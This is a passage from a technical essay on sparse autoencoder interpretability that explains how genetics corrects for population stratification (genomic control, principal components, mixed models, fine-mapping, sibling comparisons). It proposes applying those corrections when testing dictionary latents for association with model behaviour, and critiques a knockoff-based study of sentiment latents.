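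$$\tilde h = \Lambda^{-1/2}E^{\top}(h - \mu)$$

The coordinates of the whitened space are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1, apart from the effect of a small constant added to the variances for numerical stability. The SAE encodes and decodes in this space, and the reverse transformation then returns its output to the original space.

They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without whitening and compared them on SAEBench, a standard benchmark. Sparse probing here measures how accurately a single latent detects a labelled concept. Spurious correlation removal tests whether ablating 20 latents for an unwanted attribute, such as gender, stops a profession classifier from relying on that attribute. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether ablating 20 latents for one class affects the probe for that class without affecting the probes for other classes.

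| Score (higher is better) | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

ReLU SAEs improved on all three interpretability tests. Top-K SAEs improved only on sparse probing, and their changes on the other two tests were too small to distinguish from chance. Both types reconstructed the activations slightly less well. The reported 372% gain for ReLU SAEs on targeted probe perturbation starts from a score close to zero. Even after whitening, ReLU SAEs scored lower than ordinary Top-K SAEs on both ablation tests.

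Whitening also shrinks massive activations, which might explain some of its benefit. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that whitening reduced the error outside the first component by 39%, about as much as removing that component did, although total error rose to 2.4 times its usual value. But removing the component changed average probing accuracy by less than one percentage point in their tests, while whitening raised it by more than five points in Sarawatula and Klindt's tests. The two sets of tests used different tasks and numbers of latents, so the comparison is inconclusive, but whitening probably also helps in some other way.

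### Uncorrelated coordinates and uncorrelated concepts

Whitening removes correlation between the coordinates of the activation vector. It does not change which concepts occur in a text or how strongly, so the correlation between two concepts stays the same.

The correlation affects the geometry instead. Suppose two concepts have directions at right angles, strengths with a variance of 1, and a correlation of $\rho$. In coordinates along their directions, the covariance matrix and its inverse are

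$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\\rho&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-\rho\\-\rho&1\end{pmatrix}$$

After whitening, the inner product of two directions $w_i$ and $w_j$ is $w_i^{\top}C^{-1}w_j$, which gives the two concepts a cosine of $-\rho$. In the two-topic example, concepts A and B have a correlation of 0.36 and occur together in 34% of texts. Whitening doesn't change how often they occur together, but it widens the angle between their directions from 90 to about 111 degrees. Two latents at right angles in the whitened space would therefore not match A and B, and at least one of them would have to be a mixture.

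The theory behind whitening comes partly from ICA, which assumes that the hidden sources are uncorrelated. If they are, whitening puts their directions at right angles, leaving only a rotation to find. Sarawatula and Klindt illustrate the benefit by mixing two artificial sources through a random matrix. The sparsest solution roughly matches the one that best recovers the sources only after whitening. Because the mixing produced the correlation between coordinates, the simulation does not show what would happen if the sources themselves tended to fire together.

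Whitening does not remove the incentive to merge concepts either. Any SAE on whitened activations is equivalent to one on the original activations, because the encoder can incorporate the whitening and the decoder can incorporate its reversal. Sarawatula and Klindt say that they compute the reconstruction error after returning to the original space. A Top-K SAE, which does not penalize the size of its activations, can therefore represent the same dictionaries with the same errors as it could without whitening. If a merged dictionary had the lowest error before whitening, it still does afterwards. Whitening can change which solution training reaches, and perhaps lead to a better one, but it does not make the correct dictionary the optimum.

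To deal with correlation between concepts, researchers need either inputs in which one concept occurs without the other or a measurement of the hidden factor that makes them occur together. Geneticists use the second approach when they include principal components as covariates to represent ancestry, without changing the genetic data.

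## How genetics corrects for shared ancestry

In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers look for places in the genome where differences in people's DNA go along with differences in a trait, such as height or a disease. Nearly everyone has the same DNA letter at most positions, but at some positions, called variants, two versions are common. People have two copies of most chromosomes, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given version. Researchers record these counts at hundreds of thousands of positions in thousands of people, then usually test one variant at a time for an association with the trait.

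A common test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = N r^2$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $r$ is the correlation between the count and the trait. If a variant has no association with the trait, the statistic averages 1. With so many tests, some variants will score high by chance, so researchers usually require a P value below 5 in 100 million, which corresponds to a statistic of about 30.

That threshold protects against chance associations but not against confounding. *Why structure matters* (Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg, 2019) repeats a classic example about skill with chopsticks. A worldwide GWAS of this skill would mostly find variants that are more or less common in East Asia than elsewhere. These variants would not affect how well people handle chopsticks, which they learn from those around them.

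### A false association

Suppose a study draws equally from two populations. In the first, 20% of people carry a variant and 10% have a disease. In the second, 80% carry the variant and 30% have the disease. The disease rates differ because of diet, and within each population, carriers and non-carriers have the same risk.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who carry the variant | 20% | 80% | 50% |
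| Disease rate among carriers | 10% | 30% | 26% |
| Disease rate among non-carriers | 10% | 30% | 14% |

In the pooled sample, four fifths of the carriers come from the second population, so their risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. For non-carriers the proportions are reversed, which gives 14%. The variant appears to almost double the risk of disease, although it does not change anyone's risk.

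Geneticists call this population stratification. The correlation between the variant and the disease is the product of their correlations with population membership, 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. In a study of 2,000 people the statistic would be about 45, well past the threshold. A larger study would make the problem worse, since the statistic would be about 450 with 20,000 people.

If the researchers knew which population each person came from, they could compare carriers with non-carriers within each population, and the association would disappear. In practice, ancestry is often mixed, varies gradually with geography, and is missing from the records. But ancestry affects the frequencies of many variants, so researchers can estimate its influence from the rest of the genome.

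### Genomic control

If stratification inflates the statistic at one variant, it should also inflate the statistics at unrelated variants elsewhere, as Reich and Goldstein (2001) point out. Devlin and Roeder (1999), in *Genomic Control for Association Studies*, turn this into a correction. Most variants have no effect on any given disease, so the median statistic across the genome should be close to 0.456, its value when there is no association. The inflation factor is

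$$\lambda = \frac{\text{median}(\chi^2)}{0.456}$$

and the simplest version of genomic control divides every statistic by $\lambda$.

In the example, suppose that most variants differ in frequency between the two populations by only about five percentage points. With 2,000 people, $\lambda$ is then about 1.3. Dividing by it reduces the false variant's statistic from 45 to 34, which still passes the threshold. A variant that really causes the disease and is equally common in both populations might have a statistic of 35. Ancestry did not inflate that statistic, but the correction still lowers it to 27, below the threshold, so the study misses the variant.

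Devlin and Roeder worried at least as much about hidden family ties as about population structure. People with the same genetic disease are more likely than others to be distant relatives, so they are not fully independent evidence. If 1,000 cases were all related to one another about as closely as fourth cousins, and 1,000 controls were unrelated, the variance of the test would double. With 2,000 of each, it would triple. In one of their simulations, with 100,000 variants and somewhat closer ties among the cases, the standard test produced over 14,000 false positives per study. A Bayesian version of genomic control produced fewer than one, but it found only about five of the ten real associations, while the standard test found all ten.

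A uniform correction makes sense if the inflation is roughly the same for every variant. Devlin and Roeder thought this plausible because most variants seemed unlikely to be under strong selection that differed between populations. The assumption is a good approximation for inflation caused by relatedness, but some variants differ sharply in frequency between populations. For example, a variant near the lactase gene, which affects whether adults can digest milk, ranges in frequency from 20% to 80% across Europe because of past selection.

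A high $\lambda$ isn't proof of stratification either. Many traits depend on thousands of variants with small effects, and these raise the statistics too. Yang, Zaitlen and colleagues (2014), in *Advantages and pitfalls in the application of mixed model association methods*, show that without any confounding the average statistic in an ordinary regression is

$$1 + \frac{N h^2}{M}$$

where $h^2$ is the share of the trait's variance that the measured variants explain and $M$ is the effective number of independent variants, about 60,000 in humans. For a trait with $h^2 = 0.5$, a study of 100,000 people would have an average of 1.83 even if ancestry played no part. Dividing by that would discard real signal.

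### Principal components as covariates

*Principal components analysis corrects for stratification in genome-wide association studies* (Price, Patterson and colleagues, 2006) estimates each person's ancestry and adjusts every variant by the amount that ancestry predicts, instead of applying one correction to the whole genome. The method first standardises the counts for each variant and computes the covariance between every pair of people across the genome. The leading eigenvectors of the resulting covariance matrix are the principal components, and each gives every person a coordinate. In European samples, one component often runs from the northwest to the southeast.

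Let $a_j$ be person $j$'s coordinate on a component and $g_j$ the person's count for the tested variant, measured from the average. The adjusted count is

$$g_j - \gamma a_j, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sum_j a_j g_j}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

The method adjusts the trait in the same way, then bases the test on the correlation between the adjusted genotype and the adjusted trait. This is equivalent to adding the components to the regression as covariates, so it estimates an association conditional on the components.

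In the example, the leading component has one value in the first population and the opposite value in the second. The adjustment therefore subtracts each population's average from the counts and from the disease status. Only the variation within populations remains. Carriers and non-carriers in the same population have equal risk, so the correlation is zero.

Price and colleagues simulated studies with 500 cases and 500 controls, drawing 60% of the cases and 40% of the controls from one population and the rest from another. The leading component had a 99.9% correlation with population membership. They counted a variant as significant at P < 0.0001, so a well-calibrated test should flag 0.01% of harmless variants.

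| Share of variants flagged | No correction | Genomic control | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with ordinary frequency differences | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Harmless, with frequencies of 80% and 20% | 85% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Causal | 51% | 30% | 49% |

The components removed the false positives with almost no loss of power, but the loss grows when ancestry and disease are more strongly correlated. In another simulation, half the cases came from a population with no controls. The share of causal variants detected fell to 27%, the same as if the researchers had left out those 250 cases. Without controls of the same ancestry, researchers can't tell whether a variant is common among those cases because of the disease or because of their ancestry.

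They also tried the method on 488 European Americans, removing 39 outliers before the analysis. The trait was adults' ability to digest milk, which they inferred from a variant near the lactase gene. Four variants on other chromosomes looked significant, the strongest with a P value of 0.0000022 after allowing for the number of tests. Genomic control raised this to 0.0023, which is still significant. After adjustment for components, all four had a P value of 1.

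Correcting for ancestry this way requires many variants. In the same European American data, the leading component was not accurate enough for a full correction when it was computed from fewer than about 20,000 variants. Components may also represent something other than ancestry. Price and colleagues' third component showed signs of differences in laboratory treatment. In *European American Stratification in Ovarian Cancer Case Control Data*, components computed from the whole genome also highlighted three small regions where neighbouring variants are strongly correlated, including the one around the lactase gene. Adjusting for a component that mostly describes one region could remove a real association there.

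### The linear mixed model

A few components describe broad populations well, but a sample may also contain cousins, siblings and small local groups. Yu, Pressoir and colleagues (2006), in *A unified mixed-model method for association mapping*, deal with all of these at once by using the relatedness between every pair of individuals. In a common notation, the model is

$$y = W\alpha + x\beta + u + \varepsilon, \qquad u \sim N(0, \sigma^2 K), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

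Here $y$ lists everyone's trait values, $W$ holds covariates such as age and sex, and $\alpha$ holds their effects. The vector $x$ lists the counts for the tested variant, and $\beta$ is the variant's effect, which the researchers want to estimate. The term $\varepsilon$ is independent noise.

The random effect $u$ is the contribution of the rest of the genome to each person's trait. Researchers don't know its values but assume they are similar for relatives. They encode this assumption in the matrix $K$, whose entry for two people is large if they share many variants and near zero if they are unrelated. If two cousins are both tall and both carry the variant, the model counts them as less than two independent observations, because they would probably have had similar heights even without the variant.

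Yu and colleagues tested the method on 277 maize lines and 553 variants from across the genome. Few if any of the variants should have affected flowering time, so about 5% should have had P < 0.05 by chance. With a simple regression, 37.6% did. Adjusting for estimated membership in broad populations reduced this to 14.1%, and using $K$ reduced it to 6.1%. Using both gave 6.0%, and for flowering time this combination also had the highest power to detect effects that the researchers added artificially.

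Principal components and mixed models are closely related. Yang and colleagues note that their $K$ is the same matrix from which Price and colleagues compute components. Let $\ell_k$ be its $k$th eigenvalue, and let $x_k$ and $y_k$ be the coordinates of the counts and the trait along the corresponding eigenvector. Leaving out other covariates, both methods estimate the effect as

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, x_k\, y_k}{\sum_k w_k\, x_k^2}$$

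They differ only in the weights. Adjusting for ten components sets $w_k = 0$ for the ten largest eigenvalues and $w_k = 1$ for all the others. The mixed model uses

$$w_k = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 \ell_k + \sigma_e^2}$$

so it gives less weight to every direction along which people are related, and the least to the strongest, but it never ignores a direction completely.

In the example with two populations, suppose the model attributes half the trait's variance to $u$. With 2,000 people, the ancestry direction has an eigenvalue of about 6 and the others are close to 1, so it gets a weight of 0.29 and the others get 1. The false variant's statistic falls from 45 to about 5, which is no longer significant across a genome. Including the component as a covariate would reduce it to zero. The mixed model leaves some of the association because it assumes that ancestry affects the trait only as much as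 it affects a typical variant, while the difference in diet has a much larger effect. In a study of 20,000 people, the eigenvalue would be about 51, and the statistic would fall from 450 to about 1.

Researchers therefore often use both, with a few components in $W$ to correct for broad ancestry and $u$ to correct for finer relationships. According to *Including diverse and admixed populations in genetic epidemiology research*, mixed models control inflation better than components alone in studies that pool data from several groups.

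### Leaving the tested variant out of K

If researchers compute $K$ from every variant, the variant they are testing appears in the model twice, once in $x$ and once as a small part of $K$. The random effect can then account for some of its effect, which leaves less for $\beta$. When $M$ is much larger than $N$, this divides the statistic by roughly $1 + Nh^2/M$. The loss would be about 8% for 10,000 people with $h^2 = 0.5$ and $M = 60{,}000$, and increases with study size.

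Yang and colleagues simulated 10,000 people and 10,000 independent variants, with no population structure. At causal variants, the average statistic was 10.9 with ordinary regression, 9.8 with a mixed model that included the tested variants in $K$, and 13.3 with one that left them out. The last figure is higher than the one for ordinary regression because $u$ also accounts for some of the variation due to other causal variants, which leaves less noise.

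$K$ is commonly computed from all chromosomes except the one containing the tested variant. Removing only the variant itself is not enough, because neighbouring variants carry much of the same information.

Including the tested variants in $K$ is an easy mistake to overlook because it makes the average statistic across the genome 1, whether or not there was any confounding to correct. In data on 10,204 people with multiple sclerosis and 5,429 controls, the average was 3.95 without correction, 0.99 with the tested variant in $K$, and 1.23 with it left out. The remaining inflation of 0.23 is about what many small real effects would produce, and leaving the variant out gave higher statistics at 70 of 75 variants already known to be associated with the disease. Five principal components gave a similar average of 1.25, and the comparison between them and the mixed model that left the variant out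 was inconclusive.

Yang and colleagues also found that mixed models can make causal variants harder to detect in studies of rare diseases. These studies include far more patients than a random sample would, and the standard model does not account for this. In simulations of a disease that affects one person in a thousand, again with 10,000 people and 10,000 variants, a typical causal variant's P value was about 0.0009 with ordinary regression and 0.006 with the mixed model.

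### Neighbouring variants and fine-mapping

Variants can be correlated because of ancestry, but also because they lie close together on a chromosome. Parents pass on chromosomes in long pieces, so nearby variants tend to be inherited together. The reshuffling of chromosomes breaks up these combinations over many generations, but it takes a very long time to separate close neighbours. The resulting correlation is called linkage disequilibrium.

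In the pooled sample from the example, any two variants with frequencies of 20% in one population and 80% in the other have a correlation of 0.36, even if they are on different chromosomes. Adjusting for ancestry removes this correlation. Linkage disequilibrium normally affects only variants in the same stretch of a chromosome, and it is present even within a single population, so adjusting for ancestry does not remove it.

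It also leads to a different mistake, which is to attribute an effect to a variant that is only correlated with the cause. The study by Price and colleagues had not measured the variant that determines whether adults can digest milk, but it had measured a nearby variant that had a 90% correlation with it. An association with the nearby variant correctly shows that something in that region matters, but not that the nearby variant itself has any effect.

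Choosing the variant with the highest statistic does not reliably identify the causal one. Suppose a causal variant has an expected statistic of 50. A harmless neighbour whose correlation with it is 0.9 has an expected statistic of about 0.9² × 50, or roughly 40, and will have a higher statistic than the causal variant by chance in about 6% of studies. With a correlation of 0.99, this rises to about 31%.

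One approach is to add the strongest variant to the model as a covariate and test the others again. *Genomic dissection of environmental responsiveness and cross-environment productivity in fenugreek* uses a version of this that adds variants one at a time and later drops those that no longer contribute. The approach can separate two causal variants in one region, but each step selects a single variant, which may be a non-causal neighbour of the causal one.

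Fine-mapping methods instead report how uncertain the choice is. Assume for now that exactly one variant in a region has an effect, and that each is equally likely beforehand. The probability that variant $j$ is the causal one is then roughly

$$p_j = \frac{e^{\chi_j^2/2}}{\sum_i e^{\chi_i^2/2}}$$

If three variants have statistics of 40, 39 and 34, their probabilities of being causal are 60%, 37% and 3%. The first two probabilities add up to 97%, so those variants form a 95% credible set, which is a set that contains the causal variant with a probability of at least 95%. The first variant has the highest statistic, but it is only about 1.6 times as likely to be causal as the second.

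A region can have several causal variants. SuSiE ("sum of single effects"), a widely used method, represents their combined effect as a sum of parts, each of which comes from exactly one unknown variant. It estimates one part at a time, after subtracting its current estimates of the others, and repeats this until the estimates settle. It then produces a credible set for each part. If two variants are perfectly correlated, each gets half the probability, because no amount of data from that population could distinguish them.

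These probabilities depend on the model's assumptions. If the researchers have not measured the causal variant, as in the lactase example, the method will divide the probability among neighbouring variants, and may assign a very high probability to one of them. Fine-mapping also does not correct for ancestry. If stratification has inflated the statistics in a region, the credible set will contain non-causal variants.

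### Selection on height

Research on human height shows how much confounding can remain after a standard correction. Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans, and from 2012 onwards a series of papers reported that natural selection was partly responsible. Most used effect sizes from the GIANT consortium, which combined 79 studies of about 253,000 people in total. Each of the 79 studies had adjusted for principal components.

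The papers relied on polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many variants. A population's score is

$$Z = \sum_l \beta_l\, p_l$$

where $\beta_l$ is the estimated effect of variant $l$ on height and $p_l$ is its frequency in that population. If frequencies had drifted at random, some variants that increase height would have become more common in the north and others less common. The scores differed far more than random drift would predict.

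Two teams repeated the analysis in 2019 with effect sizes from the UK Biobank, a single study from which they could select about 337,000 people of British ancestry. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) measured how much more the scores varied between European populations than drift would explain. When the scores included many weakly associated variants, the test statistic was 1,100 ($P = 10^{-220}$) with GIANT's effect sizes and 64 ($P = 5 \times 10^{-7}$) with the UK Biobank's. The signal disappeared with effect sizes from siblings in the UK Biobank.

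A second test looked for variants that had recently become more common in Britain. With GIANT data, Sohail and colleagues found that versions that increase height were more likely to have become more common, and that this pattern was stronger for variants more strongly associated with height. The correlation was 0.078, with a P value of about $10^{-65}$. With UK Biobank data, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.009 and was not significant.

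*Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) compared the effect sizes for about 1,650 of GIANT's leading variants. The two sets agreed closely, with one explaining 78% of the variance in the other. Versions more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have a larger estimated effect on height in GIANT, but this pattern explained only 6% of the variance in the differences.

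Such a small bias matters because it is always in the same direction. Suppose that 1,700 variants each have a true effect of 1 unit, and that the version of each variant that increases height is equally likely to be more or less common in the north. The true effects mostly cancel, leaving a sum of around $\sqrt{1700}$, or 41 units. Now add a bias of 0.05 units to each estimate, always in favour of the version that is more common in the north. The biases add up to 85 units, about twice the sum of the true effects.

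Several safeguards failed. Some GIANT studies may have been too small to estimate their own population structure accurately. An earlier sibling analysis had seemed to confirm the result, but a software error, discovered later, had left population structure in its published effect sizes.

LD score regression, another check, relies on linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between variants. Real association signals should be stronger for variants with more correlated neighbours, because these variants also pick up their neighbours' effects, while stratification should inflate the signals of all variants about equally. Berg and colleagues found that frequency differences between populations also increase with the number of correlated neighbours, so stratification can produce the same pattern.

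The improvement in the UK Biobank came more from its sample than from statistical correction. When Berg and colleagues left out the principal components, the British sample still showed no clear sign of selection. But when the sample included people with ancestry from elsewhere in Europe, a weak signal returned in the test of recent changes, even with a mixed model.

This does not cast doubt on most of the individual variants that GIANT found. There may well have been some selection on height, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the original papers suggested. A later and larger analysis, *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, repeated the test of recent changes and found a correlation of 0.022 with ordinary effect sizes and 0.012 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.020) with effect sizes from siblings.

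### Comparing siblings

Siblings make a good comparison because they have the same ancestors. Each parent has two copies of a chromosome, and chance decides which version of a variant a child receives. If one sibling has a copy of a variant that the other lacks, this cannot be due to a difference in ancestry. Researchers can therefore regress the difference in the siblings' traits on the difference in their counts:

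$$y_1 - y_2 = \beta\,(x_1 - x_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)$$

Comparing siblings removes the effect of anything they share, including their population and the food they grew up with. In the example with two populations, siblings who differ in the variant would have the same risk of disease. Researchers would not need to measure ancestry or decide how many components to include.

Comparing siblings also removes an influence that ordinary corrections can miss. Parents' genes may affect how they raise their children, so a variant could be associated with a child's trait even if it has no effect in the child's own body. Siblings have the same parents whether or not they inherited the variant.

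The main drawback of sibling studies is lower statistical power. Berg and colleagues had about 35,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, compared with 337,000 unrelated people, and siblings differ from each other less than strangers do. Researchers therefore often use a large ordinary study to find variants and a sibling study to check their effects. But if stratification influenced which variants the large study selected, that selection can still bias a polygenic score even when the sibling estimates are sound.

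Siblings also inherit long pieces of chromosome rather than separate variants. A sibling study can provide strong evidence that a region affects height, but neighbouring variants in that region are even harder to tell apart than in a sample of unrelated people.

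## Applying the genetic corrections to dictionary latents

A developer who tests thousands of latents for an association with insulting replies has much the same problem as a geneticist who tests variants for an association with a disease. Topic can make a harmless latent look like a cause, just as ancestry can for a variant. Geneticists correct for ancestry with principal components or a mixed model. These methods could also correct for topic, but no published study seems to have used either to test SAE latents.

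### From people to prompts

| Genetic study | Study of latents |
|---|---|
| Person | Prompt |
| Number of copies of a variant | Activation of a latent on the prompt |
| Trait | Behaviour, such as how insulting the reply is |
| Ancestry | Topic, register or template family |
| Relatedness | Similarity between prompts |
| Linkage disequilibrium | Latents that fire together even within one topic |
| Chromosome | A block of related latents |
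| Siblings | Matched prompts that differ in one concept |

*Implicit Causal Models for Genome-wide Association Studies* (2017) describes the problems of ancestry and relatedness in genetics, and prompts can have both. Political prompts differ from gardening prompts the way one population differs from another. Prompts from a single template are like close relatives, because they share most of their wording and therefore many of their active latents.

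The second problem is easy to underestimate. Suppose a researcher makes 2,000 prompts from 40 templates, 50 from each. Suppose also that two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5 in a latent's activation and 0.3 in how harmful the reply is. For a latent with no effect, the average test statistic is then about

$$1 + (50 - 1) \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 8.35$$

instead of 1. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, a threshold of about 23 should keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%. But nearly 10% of the harmless latents that depend this much on the template would exceed it. The researcher has 2,000 prompts but far fewer independent pieces of evidence.

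### Testing one latent

Let $z_{ij}$ be the activation of latent $j$ on prompt $i$, averaged over the prompt's tokens, and let $y_i$ be a score for how insulting the reply is. The average should exclude the reply's tokens, because otherwise a latent that detects insults in the model's own output would look like a cause of them.

The marginal test, which ignores everything else about the prompt, fits

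$$y_i = \alpha + \beta_j z_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

and uses the statistic $N r_j^2$, where $r_j$ is the correlation between the latent's activation and the score. Suppose the "hostility" latent fires on 80% of political prompts and 20% of gardening prompts, and the model insults users in 30% and 10% of them respectively, whether or not the latent fires. These are the same numbers as in the genetic example, so 2,000 prompts would again give a statistic of about 45 for a latent with no effect.

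The version with principal components is

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta_j z_{ij} + \sum_k \gamma_k a_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $a_{ik}$ is prompt $i$'s coordinate on component $k$ of the table of prompts and latents. If one component separates political prompts from gardening prompts, $\beta_j$ depends only on comparisons within each topic, and here it would be close to zero. (Whitening activations before training a dictionary does not do this, because it leaves the association between topic and behaviour in place.)

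As in genetics, the researcher would first standardise each latent to mean 0 and variance 1, so that a few strong latents do not dominate the components. However, this gives rare latents a lot of influence. A latent that fires equally strongly on two prompts out of 2,000 has a standardised activation of about 32 on each, so a handful of latents that fire on the same two prompts could create a component that describes only those prompts. It would be safer to compute the components from latents that fire on at least, say, 1% of prompts, and then test the rarer latents separately.

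The mixed model replaces or supplements the components with a random effect:

$$y = W\alpha + z_j\beta_j + u + \varepsilon, \qquad u \sim N(0, \sigma^2 K_{-j})$$

$$K_{-j} = \frac{1}{|R_j|}\sum_{l \in R_j} \tilde z_l\, \tilde z_l^{\top}$$

Here $\tilde z_l$ lists the standardised activations of latent $l$ on all prompts, and $R_j$ is the set of latents the researcher keeps in the similarity matrix $K_{-j}$ when testing latent $j$. Two prompts from the same template have a large entry in $K_{-j}$, as two cousins would in the genetic version. The matrix $W$ holds anything the researcher already knows about the prompts, such as their length, topic and template. Geneticists often have no record of ancestry, but people who build prompt sets usually know where the prompts came from. A recorded template is a better covariate than a component that approximates it.

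### Latents to leave out of the similarity matrix

Geneticists usually leave the tested variant's whole chromosome out of the similarity matrix. *Understanding the population structure correction regression* (2021) compares the ordinary correction with a simple version of this approach and finds that the ordinary one takes less computation but gives more variable estimates.

Latents are not already divided into groups by chromosome, as genetic variants are, so researchers would have to group them into blocks themselves. The block for latent $j$ should include its near duplicates and the latents that fire with it within a single topic. Grouping latents by co-activation over all the prompts, as in the clusters that Clarke and colleagues found, would also include latents that share only a topic with latent $j$, and those need to stay in the matrix. A better approach would be to remove the main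 components first and then group the latents by the remaining correlations.

The block should also include latents that have absorbed part of the tested concept. Co-activation won't find them, because they fire when the general latent does not. Their decoder directions are a better guide, but a cut-off on cosine similarity alone could miss latents like the one for "short", which pointed only slightly towards "starts with S" but fired strongly. It is better to apply the cut-off to the cosine multiplied by the latent's typical activation when it fires.

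If the omitted block contains every latent that tracks political argument, $K_{-j}$ no longer measures how political a prompt is, and the false association returns. The choice of block therefore partly determines which shared factors count as background and which as part of the suspected cause.

The researcher can check the whole procedure by running it on data in which no latent has an effect. Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, used a similar check when applying neural network attribution to genetics. They trained networks to predict schizophrenia from 290,522 variants, used attribution to find the variants that mattered, and estimated the scores expected by chance from ten networks trained on shuffled diagnoses. Complete shuffling also breaks any link between ancestry and disease,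 so it doesn't reveal false positives due to confounding. This limitation mattered little in their Estonian sample, where adjusting for components made no difference. For latents, the researcher should shuffle the behaviour scores only among prompts with the same topic and template. This keeps the confounding and removes any other association, so a good correction should bring the average statistic close to 1.

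### Knockoffs and the 129 sentiment latents

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) is the closest published work to a corrected test of latents. It uses knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the latents that serve as controls. Each copy has the same correlations with the other latents as its original does, but carries no information about the outcome beyond what the real latents provide. A latent counts as a discovery only if it is clearly more useful than its copy for predicting the outcome.

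Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each with a positive or negative label, through Pythia-70M. From a dictionary of 32,768 latents, he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. He then fitted a logistic regression to these latents and their 512 copies, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero. The score for latent $j$ is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

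where $\tilde\beta_j$ is the coefficient of the copy. The method selects every latent with a score of at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le 0.1$$

This is meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%. The resulting threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry task-relevant information and 75% do not.

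Comparing each latent with a knockoff copy improves on testing latents one by one. Qi, Belloy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust inference with GhostKnockoffs in genome-wide association studies* that the usual methods for controlling false discoveries do not work well on marginal tests when genetic variants are correlated. A knockoff has the same correlated neighbours as the original, so a latent cannot pass merely because it fires alongside one of the other 511 latents that predicts sentiment.

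The 10% figure depends on the joint distribution of all the latents and copies staying the same when a latent is swapped with its copy. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution with the latents' means and covariances, but latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. The latent with the third-highest score was active on only 5.2% of inputs. A normally distributed copy would almost never be exactly zero, so anyone could tell it from the original without the sentiment labels. Enkhbayar says in one place that the guarantee needs no assumption of normality, which is true of knockoffs in general but not of these. Geneticists have a better starting point because they can model how variants follow one another along a chromosome, and Sesia, Sabatti and Candès (2017) build copies from such a model in *Gene Hunting with Knockoffs for Hidden Markov Models*. Nobody has a comparable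 model for latents, and it is unclear whether the normal approximation makes the true rate of false discoveries higher or lower than 10%.

The 512 latents were chosen without using the sentiment labels, so the selection did not favour latents that matched the labels by chance. But it left out more than 98% of the dictionary, including latents that fire rarely but may be very informative when they do. It also meant that the test measured whether a latent is informative given the other 511, not given the rest of the dictionary, so a latent can pass because it stands in for one of the 32,256 left out. The lactase study had the same problem when it measured only a neighbour of the causal variant.

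Hidden confounders are a further problem. Suppose reviewers are harsher about horror films, and a latent responds to horror. If the other latents do not fully capture genre, the horror latent will pass the test, correctly by the method's standard, because it does help to predict the label. *It's a wrap* (Chu, He and Sabatti, 2025) describes conditional tests of this kind as accounting for measured confounders, which leaves out unmeasured ones. Geneticists can combine knockoffs with adjustment for principal components. *Identification of putative causal loci in whole-genome sequencing data via knockoff statistics* tests a knockoff method on data from three ethnic groups, with and without adjustment for ten principal components. Enkhbayar made no such adjustment.

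He also misreads the negative scores, the lowest of which was −0.445. He suggests that latents with strongly negative scores capture misleading patterns, because their copies were more useful. But a latent with no information of its own is as likely to score below zero as above it. The formula for $\tau$ relies on this symmetry when it uses the number of large negative scores to estimate how many of the large positive ones are noise. With 129 latents selected, at most 11 can have had scores of −0.158 or lower. We would expect these negative scores from chance, so they are not evidence that the latents are misleading.

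The same symmetry undermines the claim that 75% of the latents carry no relevant information. Of the scores, 332 were positive and 180 were zero or negative. If uninformative latents were about equally likely to score above and below zero, at most about 180 of the positive scores came from them, so at least about 150 latents were informative. Some of those fell short of the threshold, so failing to pass isn't evidence that a latent has no signal. Enkhbayar also suggests that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. The guarantee applies to the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions of the study, and the share in any one set could be higher.

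Even a perfect version of this study would not show how Pythia uses the latents, because the outcome was a human label rather than the model's behaviour. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association need not mean causal importance, and Guo and colleagues make the same point about methods that control selection errors. The result is best read as a list of latents that may be causally important.

### Latents as controls for confounding in text

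Latents can also serve as the covariates in a causal study. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) considers questions such as whether reading an article on a phone makes people more likely to share it. The article's topic may influence both which device people use and whether they share the article, so the researcher needs to adjust for the text.

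They trained a small SAE on text embeddings, with 128 latents, 32 of them active at a time. They then simulated treatments and outcomes, controlling how these depended on the texts' labels and setting the true treatment effect to 2. One of their adjustment methods was matching, which compares treated and untreated texts whose latents fall into the same ranges. For comparison, they matched texts on a topic model's output.

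| Hidden confounder | Bias without adjustment | Bias with SAE matching | Bias with topic-model matching | Treated texts kept by SAE matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post about computers | 0.153 | 0.036 | 0.115 | 0.29% |
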